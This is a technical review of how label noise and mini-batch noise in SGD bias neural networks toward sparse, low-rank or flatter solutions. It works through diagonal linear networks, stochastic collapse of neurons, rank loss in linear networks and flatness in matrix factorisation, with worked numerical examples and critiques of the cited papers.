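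In the two-input example, the set containing only input 1 passes because input 2 is twice input 1 and h₂ = 4 exceeds 2 × h₁ = 2. The set containing only input 2 fails because input 1 is half of input 2 and h₁ = 1 does not exceed ½ × h₂ = 2.

The noise must also be moderate. For standard Gaussian inputs, recovery requires λ to be below roughly the smallest non-zero coefficient of the target. If λ is above roughly the largest coefficient, all coefficients decay to zero. The theorems do not cover values of λ between these two thresholds.

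Under these conditions, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that the unneeded coefficients decay exponentially to zero. The others keep fluctuating around the Lasso solution by an amount of order √λ, because the labels never stop changing.

The decay takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), which again scales as 1/η² for fixed σ and B. The simulation used 40 examples, 100 coefficients (four of them non-zero), a learning rate of 0.1 and label noise with variance 0.001. With these settings and full batches, the formula implies that an unneeded coefficient takes about 4 million steps to fall by a factor of e. Full-batch descent and SGD both recovered the target, up to the expected fluctuations, when they used label noise, but neither did without it.

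### Mini-batch noise as a smaller start

Mini-batch noise alone can also make these networks sparser, but only until they fit the data. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that this noise has the same effect as starting gradient flow from smaller weights.

The rule for uⱼvⱼ explains why. If u and v both start at α, the earlier sinh formula for gradient flow becomes wⱼ = 2α² sinh(2sⱼ), where sⱼ is proportional to the accumulated push on coefficient j. With mini-batches, the final coefficients have the same form, up to small corrections, except that the shrunken product uⱼvⱼ replaces α². The effective starting weight is therefore

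αⱼ = α × exp(−2η² × sum over steps of r²xⱼ²).

In Pesme and colleagues' continuous-time version, the exponent is proportional to the learning rate, to hⱼ/n and to the integral of the training loss over time. The effective start is therefore smaller when the network accumulates more loss before it fits the data perfectly.

The formula also explains the two different L1 norms. Gradient flow from tiny starting weights αⱼ approximately minimises the sum of log(1/αⱼ)|wⱼ|, which is the plain L1 norm if all αⱼ are equal. (For more general diagonal networks, *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the limit of infinitesimal initial weights gives a modified L1 norm.) At every step, label noise adds an amount proportional to hⱼ to each logarithm, so the hⱼ terms eventually dominate. In the two-input example, they outweigh the equal starting terms after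 about 11,500 steps.

Pesme and colleagues proved that, for small α, the loss integral is of order ‖w‖₁ log(‖w‖₁/α²), where ‖w‖₁ is the smallest L1 norm of any exact fit. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, the ratio of the effective starting point to the actual starting point is at most a power of α, so the benefit is larger when the initial weights are small. In the lazy regime, by contrast, they expect SGD and gradient flow to reach the same solution, and their experiments suggest this too.

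They summarise the result as slower convergence giving a better bias, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η. Halving η doubles the number of steps and leaves the loss integral roughly unchanged. Because the exponent contains a further factor of η, a smaller learning rate weakens the effect, even though training takes more steps.

Pesme and colleagues tested the prediction on problems with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of which were non-zero. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, used its loss curve to calculate the effective starting weights, and then ran full-batch gradient descent from those weights. The second run reached almost the same solution as SGD. This strongly supports the mechanism, because the second run had no noise. The learning rate was the largest at which training converged, so the size of the benefit does not apply to small learning rates.

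The paper's claim that SGD always generalises better than gradient flow is too broad. The theorem shows that every effective starting weight is smaller under SGD. This improves predictions when the target is sparse and the inputs have similar scales, as in the experiments. When the input scales are very unequal, the uneven shrinkage can favour a different set of coefficients, as it does under label noise.

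### Newer results without the small-step limit

Pesme and colleagues analyze a continuous approximation of SGD. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, analyze the discrete steps directly and allow any number of layers. They prove that gradient descent converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from slightly altered initial weights, and they extend the analysis to SGD. For gradient descent, the alteration is at most proportional to the largest learning rate. Earlier work on deep diagonal networks required exponentially small steps. Their results apply to data the network can fit exactly, so they refine the account of mini-batch noise but do not cover persistent label noise.

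García Malaxechebarría and colleagues keep the learning rate fixed and let the number of coefficients grow instead. In this limit, the randomness of SGD averages out, and a deterministic equation predicts both the test loss and the trace of the Hessian throughout training. At larger learning rates, their approximation matches simulations better than the continuous process of Pesme and colleagues does.

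So far, we can conclude little about sparsity from this. Each step uses a new Gaussian example with a correct label, so the data eventually determine all the coefficients, leaving no choice among exact fits. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues leave implicit bias to future work.

### What depends on the parametrisation

The weighted L1 penalty depends on having exactly two layers. If each coefficient is a product of three weights, the lowest sharpness for given coefficients is proportional to the sum of hⱼ|wⱼ|^(4/3). This penalty has zero slope at zero, so it doesn't force small coefficients to vanish. For inputs (1, 2) and target 2, the flattest exact fit is (1.6, 0.2) with three layers, compared with (2, 0) with two. With p weights per coefficient, the exponent is 2 − 2/p, so the penalty approaches a weighted squared L2 penalty as p grows. Adding layers therefore makes the flattest solution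 less sparse, although it helps noiseless training from small initial weights approach the sparse solution.

Each input also needs its own weights. Consider a fully connected linear network with one output, f = aᵀWx, where W is the hidden layer and a holds the output weights. Its sharpness at an exact fit is the average of ‖Wx‖² + ‖a‖²‖x‖². Since aᵀWx must equal the label y, ‖Wx‖ is at least |y|/‖a‖, and the sharpness is at least

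2 × √(average y² × average ‖x‖²).

This bound depends only on the data, and every set of coefficients that fits the data can reach it with suitable weights. In the two-input example, the lowest sharpness is about 8.9 whether the coefficients are (2, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.8). Minimising sharpness therefore does not favour sparse coefficients in this network. It does constrain the hidden layer. At the bound, Wx is a multiple of a for every training input, so the layer acts as a single neuron on the training data.

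## How can noise shrink weights and lower their rank?

Besides causing a slow drift along a set of minimisers, noise can simplify a network by pushing weights toward zero. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, no example gives them a gradient, so they stay at zero. Near zero, their gradients are small, and so is the noise in those gradients. Noise that shrinks with a weight tends to push the weight closer to zero, sometimes against the gradient of the loss.

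### Noise in proportion to the weight

Take a single weight θ that changes according to

dθ = aθ dt + sθ dW,

where dW is random noise with mean zero and variance dt. If a is positive, the first term pushes θ away from zero. The second term makes it fluctuate by an amount proportional to its own size.

Over a short time Δt, this multiplies θ by 1 + aΔt + s√Δt z, where z is a standard normal random number. Since log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, log θ changes by about (a − s²/2)Δt on average. With a = 0.1 and s = 0.5, log θ falls by 0.025 per unit of time on average, even though the average of θ grows like e^(0.1t). The table shows results from many independent runs that start at θ = 1.

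| Time | Median of θ | Average of θ | Runs above their starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 22,000 | 31% |
| 400 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 16% |
| 1,600 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁶⁹ | 2% |

The average keeps growing because a shrinking minority of values are enormous. Practitioners usually train a network once, so the median is a better guide than the average. The weight decays here even though the gradient pushes it outwards. The random walk that HaoChen and colleagues used to explain sparsity is the case a = 0.

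### Sets that SGD cannot leave

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call a set of weight settings *invariant* if SGD that starts in the set stays there, whatever the learning rate, batch size and sequence of mini-batches. They focus on two kinds of invariant set. In both, the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

In the first kind of invariant set, a hidden neuron has zero incoming weights, zero bias and zero outgoing weights. The gradient for the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's output, and the gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights. So both gradients are zero if the activation function maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do. In the second kind, two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. They receive the same gradient from every example, so they remain identical.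 A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 invariant sets of the first kind and 4,950 of the second.

The second kind follows from a mirror symmetry. Swapping two neurons leaves the loss unchanged, so two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients. This is true for each example, whatever its label, so mini-batch noise and label noise can't separate them, although independent Gaussian noise on every weight would do so immediately.

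### When a neuron collapses

Suppose θ = 0 is an invariant set and h is the curvature of the training loss there. Near zero the gradient is about hθ, so a = −h. The noise strength s² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts SGD, modelled in continuous time, if

h + s²/2 > 0,

and does not if this sum is negative. "Attracts" means that weights that start close enough to the set will stay close to it, with a probability as near to 1 as desired. In more dimensions they prove only a sufficient condition, because a set can attract along some directions and repel along others.

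Strong enough noise can therefore hold the weights at a point where h is negative, such as a saddle point or even a local maximum of the loss. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which has minima at ±1.22 and a local maximum at zero. Noise holds the weight at zero when its strength s exceeds √3, or about 1.73. In their simulations with s = 0.1, the weight stayed near one of the minima. With s = 1, it spread out towards zero, and the formula for its long-run distribution has peaks at ±0.71. With s = 2.5, it collapsed to zero, even though the training loss is higher there than at the minima.

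Consider a single neuron with one input, trained with label noise, whose activation function has slope 1 at zero. The neuron collapses when ησ²/2 exceeds the signal, |Σxy|/Σx², which is the absolute slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 such neurons at each noise level, with 32 training examples and very small starting weights, and found that collapse began abruptly at the predicted noise level.

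The two-weight network from the beginning is such a neuron, with a signal of 1. For discrete steps, its exact threshold is σ² = 1 + 2/η. Collapse requires label noise with σ above 14 at η = 0.01 and above 45 at η = 0.001, though the label is only 1. So at small learning rates, realistic noise will not make a neuron collapse if the data strongly support it. If the signal is zero, any amount of noise causes collapse in this model.

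This explains why the factored networks of Arditi and colleagues collapsed. The shortcuts already computed the target, so the trained products were not needed, and zero was an invariant point. If a single trained matrix replaces each product, noisy labels still produce gradients at zero, so zero is not invariant.

### Vanishing and duplicate neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapsed neurons in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry may create further invariant sets. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10 per cent of the largest norm in its layer. They then grouped the remaining neurons into clusters of near-identical ones and counted each cluster as one independent neuron.

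After training, several layers contained large clusters, and neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory requires. Higher learning rates generally left a smaller fraction of independent neurons. In VGG-16 the fraction dropped steeply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512.

The cutoff Chen and colleagues use for "identical" neurons may be looser than they describe. They describe it as 10 per cent of the neurons' norms, but they also give it as 0.1 on a scale that uses squared distance, which would let two neurons of equal norm differ by up to about 32 per cent of that norm. Unrelated neurons score about 2 on this scale, so even the looser cutoff picks out strong similarity.

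A bigger problem is that these runs also used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. In the usual implementation, this combination multiplies a weight that gets no gradient from the data by about 1 − 0.005η per step. Over 100,000 steps, such a weight shrinks by a factor of about 150 at η = 0.01 and by a factor of e⁵⁰ at η = 0.1. Weight decay could therefore have removed unused neurons at higher learning rates even without noise.

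The experiments with fresh label noise are better evidence, because they held the learning rate and weight decay fixed for a million steps. More label noise left fewer independent neurons. In the theory, a smaller batch should act like a higher learning rate, but the number of independent neurons changed with batch size in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling without replacement and random image transformations may be responsible.

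They also tested how long the phase at a high learning rate should last by training both networks at a rate of 0.1 and lowering it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the networks that stayed longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons and reached higher test accuracy after the rate was lowered. This shows that the weights keep simplifying after the loss levels off, but weight decay also had longer to act.

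### Rank loss in linear networks

Noise can also remove a direction from the hidden layer while every neuron remains active. Take a linear network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons. Neuron i has incoming weight wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and the input is always 1. A step with residual r changes each neuron by the two-weight rule, and multiplying out gives

w₁a₂ − w₂a₁ → (w₁a₂ − w₂a₁)(1 − η²r²).

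Label noise drives the determinant w₁a₂ − w₂a₁ to zero, shrinking it by the same factor as the imbalance, while gradient flow keeps it constant. The determinant is zero when one neuron's weights are a multiple of the other's.

For example, suppose the target is 1 and the neurons start at (2, 0.25) and (0.5, 1), which already fit it. Each step multiplies both sums wᵢ + aᵢ by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Apart from the jitter, label noise therefore moves the neurons to (0.83, 0.83) and (0.55, 0.55). Both neurons still have nonzero weights, but together they now act as one neuron, and the network computes the same function as before.

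Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, in *SGD vs GD* (2024), prove the general version for two-layer linear networks with p inputs, k outputs and l hidden neurons. They place the incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden neuron side by side in one row of a matrix Θ, which has l rows and p + k columns. Under gradient flow, det(ΘᵀΘ) is constant, so a matrix Θ that starts with full rank keeps it. In a continuous-time model of label noise,

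det(ΘᵀΘ) at time t = its starting value × exp(−2ηδk tr(XᵀX)t),

where δ is the variance of the label noise and X is the matrix of inputs, both in the paper's scaling. The weights move randomly, but this determinant follows a fixed curve, whatever the starting weights.

A determinant is the product of eigenvalues, so it reaches zero when any one of them does. As Varre and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem therefore proves only that the weights lose at least one direction, not that they converge to the lowest rank that fits the data. The theorem is also trivial when the hidden layer has fewer than p + k neurons, because the determinant is then zero from the start.

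To see whether more directions disappear, Varre and colleagues derived an equation for the individual singular values of the first layer in a network with one output. The equation contains noise proportional to the singular values, as in the scalar model, and a repulsion that tends to raise the larger of any two singular values and lower the smaller. Together these effects should push the redundant singular values towards zero. Varre and colleagues have not solved the full equation, so this part of the explanation is incomplete.

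Their simulations showed more than the theorem proves. In a network with five inputs, two outputs and ten hidden neurons, label noise drove three of the first layer's five singular values towards zero, leaving two, the same as the number of outputs. Without noise, those three stayed at about their original size. In a ReLU network that learned to imitate three neurons, training with label noise aligned the hidden neurons with the directions of those three.

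Ordinary mini-batch noise also lowers the determinant. If the network can fit its data exactly, the total reduction depends on the loss accumulated over training, as in diagonal networks.

### From the lazy to the rich regime

The 2026 study of two-layer linear networks by Zhang and colleagues follows the sizes of the neurons instead of the rank. The network has m hidden neurons and one output. Neuron i has a vector of incoming weights wᵢ and a single outgoing weight aᵢ. A step on input x with residual r changes aᵢ by −ηr(wᵢ·x) and wᵢ by −ηraᵢx. The cross terms cancel as in the two-weight network, which leaves

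change in (‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ²) = ‖change in wᵢ‖² − (change in aᵢ)².

At the start, wᵢ has a length of about 1 and the outgoing weight aᵢ is about 1/√m. The change in wᵢ is small because it is proportional to aᵢ, so the last term dominates. Every jump in aᵢ, up or down, therefore reduces the left-hand side by the square of the jump. Label noise keeps the outgoing weights jumping, but they stay close to zero, so ‖wᵢ‖² has to shrink.

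With standard normal inputs, ‖wᵢ‖² shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step to leading order, the same rate at which the imbalance shrinks in the two-weight network. To isolate the cause, Zhang and colleagues also analysed an artificial process in which each outgoing weight switches at random between −η^(1/4), 0 and η^(1/4), while the first layer follows noiseless gradient descent. The average of ‖wᵢ‖² still falls to √η within 1/η² steps, so oscillation in the second layer is enough to shrink the first layer's weights.

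Their main theorem concerns the departure from the lazy regime, in which weights barely move. They count the network as lazy while every wᵢ is within 1/√m of its starting point. With high probability, all neurons have left this range by step

T₁ = 384√(log m)/(σ²η²√m).

For η = 0.01, σ = 1 and m = 10,000, T₁ is about 117,000 steps. This bound is conservative, since at the leading-order rate a neuron would cross the line after about 200 steps. But crossing the line means little by itself, because with 10,000 neurons it is a movement of only 1 per cent of a neuron's length.

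A second phase begins when every ‖wᵢ‖ and |aᵢ| is at most √η. The network then trains like one that started from small weights. The outgoing weight aᵢ and the component of wᵢ along the target's coefficients make each other grow exponentially, while the other components of wᵢ hardly change. The neurons therefore line up with the target before the network converges to it.

The proof does not connect the two phases. Zhang and colleagues analyse the second phase using plain gradient descent without label noise. The artificial process also does not reach the second phase, because an average squared length of √η corresponds to a typical length of η^(1/4), which is larger than √η. But in their simulations of the full procedure, the neurons first shrank and then aligned, as the two-phase account predicts.

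The theorem's conditions are also extreme. Zhang and colleagues require a width m of at least the order of 1/√η and a learning rate η of at most 1/C⁹⁶, where C is a large constant. By their definition, C is at least e even if no input has a norm above 1, so the learning rate must be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴² and the width at least of the order of 10²¹. The target's coefficients must also have a norm of at most m^(−1/4). The theorem is therefore useful for its mechanism, which the simple identity above already shows, but not for predicting when a practical network will leave the lazy regime.

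This shrinkage is also more closely tied to sharpness than collapse at a saddle point is. By the earlier formula for this network, shrinking the incoming weights while the outgoing ones stay small lowers the sharpness. So the identity describes the slow drift neuron by neuron.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same transition in a WideResNet, a wide image classifier, trained on 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, its loss curves stayed close to those of a linearised model, which is typical of the lazy regime. With label noise, the curves differed more, and the norm of the first layer's weights fell noticeably. The fall in the norm is the more convincing result because the linearised model had no label noise, so the noisy labels themselves could explain some of the difference in the loss curves.

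Their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, described at the start, also agree with the theory's prediction of simpler networks. Label noise raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points and left the networks more accurate after pruning. This evidence is indirect, because the theory covers regression with a linear network and the experiment didn't measure neuron alignment or layer rank. The runs also had no weight decay, so label noise may have supplied some of the shrinkage that weight decay normally provides. Comparing against a baseline with well-tuned weight decay would test this.

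### When the task needs the lost capacity

Collapse is harmless if it removes neurons or directions that the network does not need. But collapse depends on how strongly the training data support a feature, not on whether the feature is useful on new data.

Chen and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network whose singular values evolve separately. If a feature has strength q in the training data and the gradient noise has variance σ², the network never learns the feature when q is below ησ²/2, where η is the learning rate. Above this threshold, the learned strength averages q − ησ²/2, because its logarithm stops drifting only at that average. With a threshold of 0.1, features of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.05 end at averages of 0.9, 0.4 and 0. The Lasso also shrinks coefficients by subtracting a constant and setting small ones to zero.

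In one simulation, the target had eight real features with strengths between 0.5 and 1, and fixed label noise added many weaker, spurious ones. Runs with more gradient noise learned fewer of the spurious features and had a lower test loss. But a real feature that appears in only a few examples can be just as weak as a spurious one, and the same noise would suppress it.

Lowering the learning rate can bring a feature back, because the weights approach zero without reaching it. If η falls by a factor of ten in the example above, the threshold drops to 0.01 and the feature of strength 0.05 starts to grow again. But it grows slowly, taking about 250/η steps to go from a strength of 10⁻¹⁰ to half its final value. Stronger features recover sooner, so a short final phase at a low learning rate restores them but not the weakest ones.

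The threshold is proportional to η, so noise does not remove strong features at small learning rates. Corlouer and colleagues reach a consistent result for deep linear networks. Each singular value ends exactly at its target without label noise, as under gradient flow, and fluctuates in a narrow range around the target when label noise is added. They assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, so their analysis leaves out the redundant directions that noise removes in the work of Varre and colleagues.

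Weight decay can make the loss of rank permanent. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), Wang and Jacot show that in deep linear networks with an L2 penalty on the weights, SGD can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but not back. In matrix completion, this means SGD can escape solutions whose rank is too high, given enough steps, but a run that falls below the required rank cannot recover at the same settings. Wang and Jacot suggest starting with a penalty small enough to reach at least the right rank, then alternating between high learning rates, which allow jumps, and low ones, which let the weights settle.

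## Do flatter minima have simpler hidden layers?

Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian, so it tends to move a network toward the flattest perfect fits. Theorists have worked out what those look like for a few architectures. These fits are simpler than most others, but "simple" means something different in almost every result.

### The flattest factorisation of a matrix

*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks with L layers, whose weight matrices multiply to a single matrix M. Each training example supplies a measurement matrix A of the same size as M. The network multiplies each entry of A by the matching entry of M and outputs the sum. The label is the same sum with an unknown target matrix in place of M. When there are fewer measurements than entries in M, many matrices M fit the labels.

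Take two layers, M = W₂W₁, with p inputs and k outputs. The output's gradient is AW₁ᵀ for the second layer and W₂ᵀA for the first. If the entries of A are independent standard normal numbers, averaging the squared lengths gives

sharpness ≈ k‖W₁‖² + p‖W₂‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. For a given product M, the smallest possible value is 2√(pk) times the *nuclear norm* of M, the sum of its singular values. The two-weight network has the same trade-off, since w₁² + w₂² is at least 2|w₁w₂|.

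The nuclear norm treats singular values as the L1 norm treats coefficients, so minimising it often sets many of them to zero and gives a low-rank matrix. The hidden layer is then simple too. At the minimum of this expression, W₁ and W₂ each have the same rank as M, so neither layer keeps a direction that the product does not use. (With three or more layers, a middle layer can keep extra components if its neighbours ignore them.)

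For L layers, the smallest Hessian trace is L(pk)^(1/L) times the nuclear norm raised to the power 2 − 2/L. This always increases with the nuclear norm, so depth does not change which product is flattest. Depth can change this in diagonal networks, where the power applies to each coefficient separately. For example, suppose one matrix has singular values 2 and 0, and another has 1.1 and 1.1. With three layers and constant factors omitted, the full network gives 2^(4/3) ≈ 2.5 for the first and 2.2^(4/3) ≈ 2.9 for the second, so the rank-one matrix is flatter. A diagonal network gives about 2.5 and 2 × 1.1^(4/3) ≈ 2.3, so the rank-two matrix is flatter. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference to the off-diagonal weights, because the output is sensitive to them even when they are zero, and the trace includes that sensitivity.

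### What the measurements must satisfy

The theorem replaces the Gaussian assumption with a *restricted isometry property*. For every rank-one matrix X, the average squared measurement of X must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of X's squared entries. The nuclear norm of the flattest fit is then at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest nuclear norm of any fit. For δ = 0.1, this factor is 1.22. If the measurements are Gaussian and δ is fixed, a number of measurements proportional to p + k is enough for this property to hold. Because the result is approximate, it does not guarantee that the flattest fit has the lowest possible rank.

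The condition excludes some familiar problems. In matrix completion, each measurement gives one entry of the matrix. If an entry is never measured, a matrix that is non-zero only there has rank one, but all its measurements are zero, so the condition fails. In ordinary regression, each measurement gives one output for one input. The condition then requires the inputs to span the input space, which leaves only one matrix that fits.

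For two layers, Gatmiry and colleagues also give an exact formula for the lowest possible sharpness, due to Ding and colleagues, that holds for any measurements. In ordinary regression, the formula gives the same value for every linear function that fits the data exactly, regardless of the number of outputs. Flatness therefore doesn't distinguish between these functions, and the same is true in the fully connected network with one output.

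Flatness can even favour high rank when there is only one measurement. Suppose we know only that the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix sum to 2. By the paper's formula for this case, a three-layer network is flattest at the identity matrix, which has rank two. Its sharpness there is 6, compared with about 7.6 at the rank-one diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0. With two layers, the sharpness is 4 at both matrices.

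### Does training reach the low-rank solution?

The 2023 theorem describes the flattest fit but does not show that training with label noise reaches it. The evidence for that comes from simulations. Gatmiry and colleagues used a 60 × 60 target of rank 3 and 600 Gaussian measurements, one for every six entries. They trained networks with 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers at a learning rate of 0.01. With label noise, sharpness and the nuclear norm fell together, and the nuclear norm approached its smallest possible value, which they had computed separately. Test loss also dropped sharply. For comparison, the fit with the smallest L2 norm has an expected error of five sixths of the target's squared size.

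Mini-batch SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test loss. Even after its training loss had fallen to about 10⁻¹², the loss occasionally spiked, and sharpness and the nuclear norm decreased during these spikes. The researchers suspect an instability but have no complete explanation. Because of the spikes, the run without label noise is not a clean example of small-step training at this learning rate.

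Blanc and colleagues earlier ran a similar test with a symmetric matrix, M = UUᵀ, where the expected sharpness is also proportional to the nuclear norm. They used 2,500 measurements of a 100 × 100 target of rank 5 and started from the identity matrix. The test error went to zero with label noise but levelled off at a high value without it. Since the identity has full rank, small initialization cannot explain the recovery.

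Low sharpness is meaningful only relative to other fits of the same data. In a two-layer linear network, doubling every label doubles the lowest possible sharpness but leaves the rank unchanged. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* shows that, from the same starting weights, SGD can flatten the solution when the labels are smaller and sharpen it when they are larger.

The answer also depends on how sharpness is measured. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) gives an exact formula for the largest Hessian eigenvalue instead of the trace. By this measure, a minimiser is flattest if the largest singular values of certain products of its layers satisfy a condition. The remaining singular values don't have to be small or few. Weight decay can make all global minima equally flat. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) shows that when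 each layer is a single number and the loss includes an L2 penalty, all global minima almost always have the same Hessian eigenvalues. In the two-weight network, for example, a small penalty leaves only two mirror-image minima.

### When all neurons do the same work

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, found the flattest fits of a non-linear network. It has m hidden neurons, and its output is

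φ(θ₁·x) + φ(θ₂·x) + … + φ(θₘ·x),

where φ is the activation function and θⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j. Training changes only these weights, as every output weight stays at 1. If the inputs have length 1, the sharpness of a perfect fit is the average over examples of the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over neurons.

When φ‴ is positive, the flattest fit divides the output equally among the neurons. Let u = φ(z) be a neuron's contribution to the output on one example. Its share of the sharpness, φ′(z)², has slope 2φ″(z) with respect to u. This slope rises with u, so each further unit of output adds more sharpness than the last. For example, suppose two neurons with φ(z) = z³ + z must produce a total of 2 on one example. The sharpness is 4² + 1² = 17 if one neuron produces the whole output, and about 11.5 if each contributes 1.

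When the training inputs are linearly independent, each neuron can have any value on each example, so equal sharing is possible on all examples at once. At the flattest fit, every neuron therefore satisfies

θⱼ·xᵢ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m).

The theorem requires φ′ and φ‴ to be positive everywhere, which is true of z³ + z but not of ReLU or tanh. It also requires the inputs to be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. It places no condition on the width m.

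Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that label-noise SGD reaches this solution from any starting weights, which the general drift theorems don't guarantee. This result also requires that βφ″ ≤ (φ′)²φ‴ for some positive β. If the learning rate is small enough, the weights get as close as desired to the lowest sharpness, with high probability, in a number of steps proportional to 1/(η²σ²), up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that every stationary point of the sharpness is a global minimum. Near such a point, the sharpness is also convex along the set of minimisers, so the final approach is exponentially fast.

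The pure cube, φ(z) = z³, shows why the conditions matter. In its flattest fits, the neurons also contribute equally to the output. But because its slope is zero at zero, the sharpness is stationary but not minimal when one neuron produces the whole output and the others are at zero. The cube also fails the extra condition near zero, so the convergence proof does not cover it.

### What "rank one" means

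The *feature matrix* in this theorem has one row per neuron and one column per training example. The entry for neuron j and example i is θⱼ·xᵢ, the neuron's value before the activation function. At the flattest fit all the rows are identical, so the matrix has rank one.

This does not mean that the network found a simple pattern in the labels. The shared row contains a separate number for every example, and the theorem holds for any labels, including random ones. With linearly independent inputs, a single neuron can fit all the labels.

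The neurons' weights can also differ. Any part of θⱼ perpendicular to all the training inputs affects neither the outputs nor the sharpness on those inputs, so label noise never changes it. Two neurons with the same activation on every training example can therefore have different activations on a new one.

If the starting weights lie in the span of the inputs, all m neurons become identical, and the network computes mφ(θ·x), where θ is their shared weight vector. The inputs with an output below any given value then form a half-space. θ is the smallest-norm vector that satisfies θ·xᵢ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m) for every training example. For φ(z) = z³ + z and a large m, θ·x is small, and φ is almost linear in that range. The network therefore makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression trained from zero, which reaches its solution without noise.

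The result also depends on equal output weights. If neuron j has a fixed output weight aⱼ, the flattest fit requires φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ) to equal cᵢ/aⱼ, where cᵢ is the same for every neuron. The matrix of φ″ values then has rank one, but the feature matrix may not.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested small networks within and beyond the theorem's conditions. With three inputs, three examples and ten neurons, all but one eigenvalue of the feature matrix went to zero. With six examples in five dimensions, two eigenvalues stayed above zero, the smallest rank that could fit the data. With 15 examples in ten dimensions, the feature matrix kept a high rank, but neurons formed clusters. The plot of this clustering shows 12 of the 30 neurons, selected by where their features lay, so it is weaker evidence than the eigenvalues.

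Blanc and colleagues obtained a related result for tanh networks in which both layers train, but only for a single training example. At a local minimum of the sharpness, each neuron either contributes nothing or makes the same contribution as every other active neuron.

### Fewer bends in one dimension

The oldest structural result for ReLU networks, from Blanc and colleagues, concerns the function learned by a two-layer network with one input, an extra linear term and constant, and both layers trained. The graph of this function is a chain of straight segments that bends upwards or downwards where they meet. If the network fits the data perfectly but switches between upward and downward bends more often than the data require between the first and last training points, some small change to the weights lowers the sharpness without changing the output at any training point.

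For example, if the data lie on a convex curve, the flattest fits are convex between the outermost points. If three of the data points lie on a line, these fits must be straight between them. But a convex function can have many kinks, so the theorem limits unnecessary wiggles more than it limits kinks.

In an experiment with 12 points, plain SGD produced visibly different curves from five random starts, while label noise produced simple curves from all ten of its starts. The proof treats the slope of ReLU at its kink as zero because the general drift theorem requires smooth networks. Blanc and colleagues warn that counting changes in bending does not extend naturally to inputs of more than one dimension.

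### Fewer active neurons in classifiers

Simplicity can also mean that few neurons respond to an input. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) gave each label a probability p of being replaced with a random class at every training step. They then measured the share of hidden neurons that were active, meaning above zero, for a typical input.

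In the clearest example, a network had to learn from 240 points in 60 dimensions whether a point's largest coordinate, ignoring signs, was 1 or 0.7. With noise at p = 0.2, about 20 per cent of the network's 240 hidden neurons were active for a typical input, compared with 40 per cent without noise. Test error was 21 per cent with noise and 49 per cent without, which is close to guessing. On the MNIST handwritten digits, noise at p = 0.1 reduced the share of active neurons from 25 to 6 per cent.

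For CIFAR-10, Cornacchia and colleagues instead used *label smoothing*, which replaces the random labels with their fixed average. The active share in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-20 fell from 46.9 to 27.5 per cent, while test accuracy stayed slightly above 92 per cent.

The smoothing result suggests that the slow drift is not the only cause of sparse activity. Smoothed labels change the expected loss, so they can change the network's activity even without label noise. However, label noise gave sparser activity than smoothing in the paper's other experiments, so the randomness may also contribute.

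They also found that activity on MNIST became sparser even when only one layer was trained, which suggests that the drift was not the cause. If the output weights of a two-layer ReLU network are fixed, the gradient of its output changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some example. The sensitivity that label noise would reduce is constant between these switches, so it gives the weights no direction to drift in. Blanc and colleagues had also found no such regularisation with a single trainable layer.

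Cornacchia and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which misclassified examples shrink the weights. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network scales the network's output N(x) by the same factor. With labels y = ±1, a small gradient step on an example therefore changes each layer's squared norm by a positive multiple of yN(x). Since yN(x) is negative when the network misclassifies the example, the step shrinks every layer. Correctly classified examples make the layers grow, and the two effects balance at the minimum of the expected loss. The mechanism helps to explain why noisy labels keep weights finite in classification, but it does not favour one minimiser over another.

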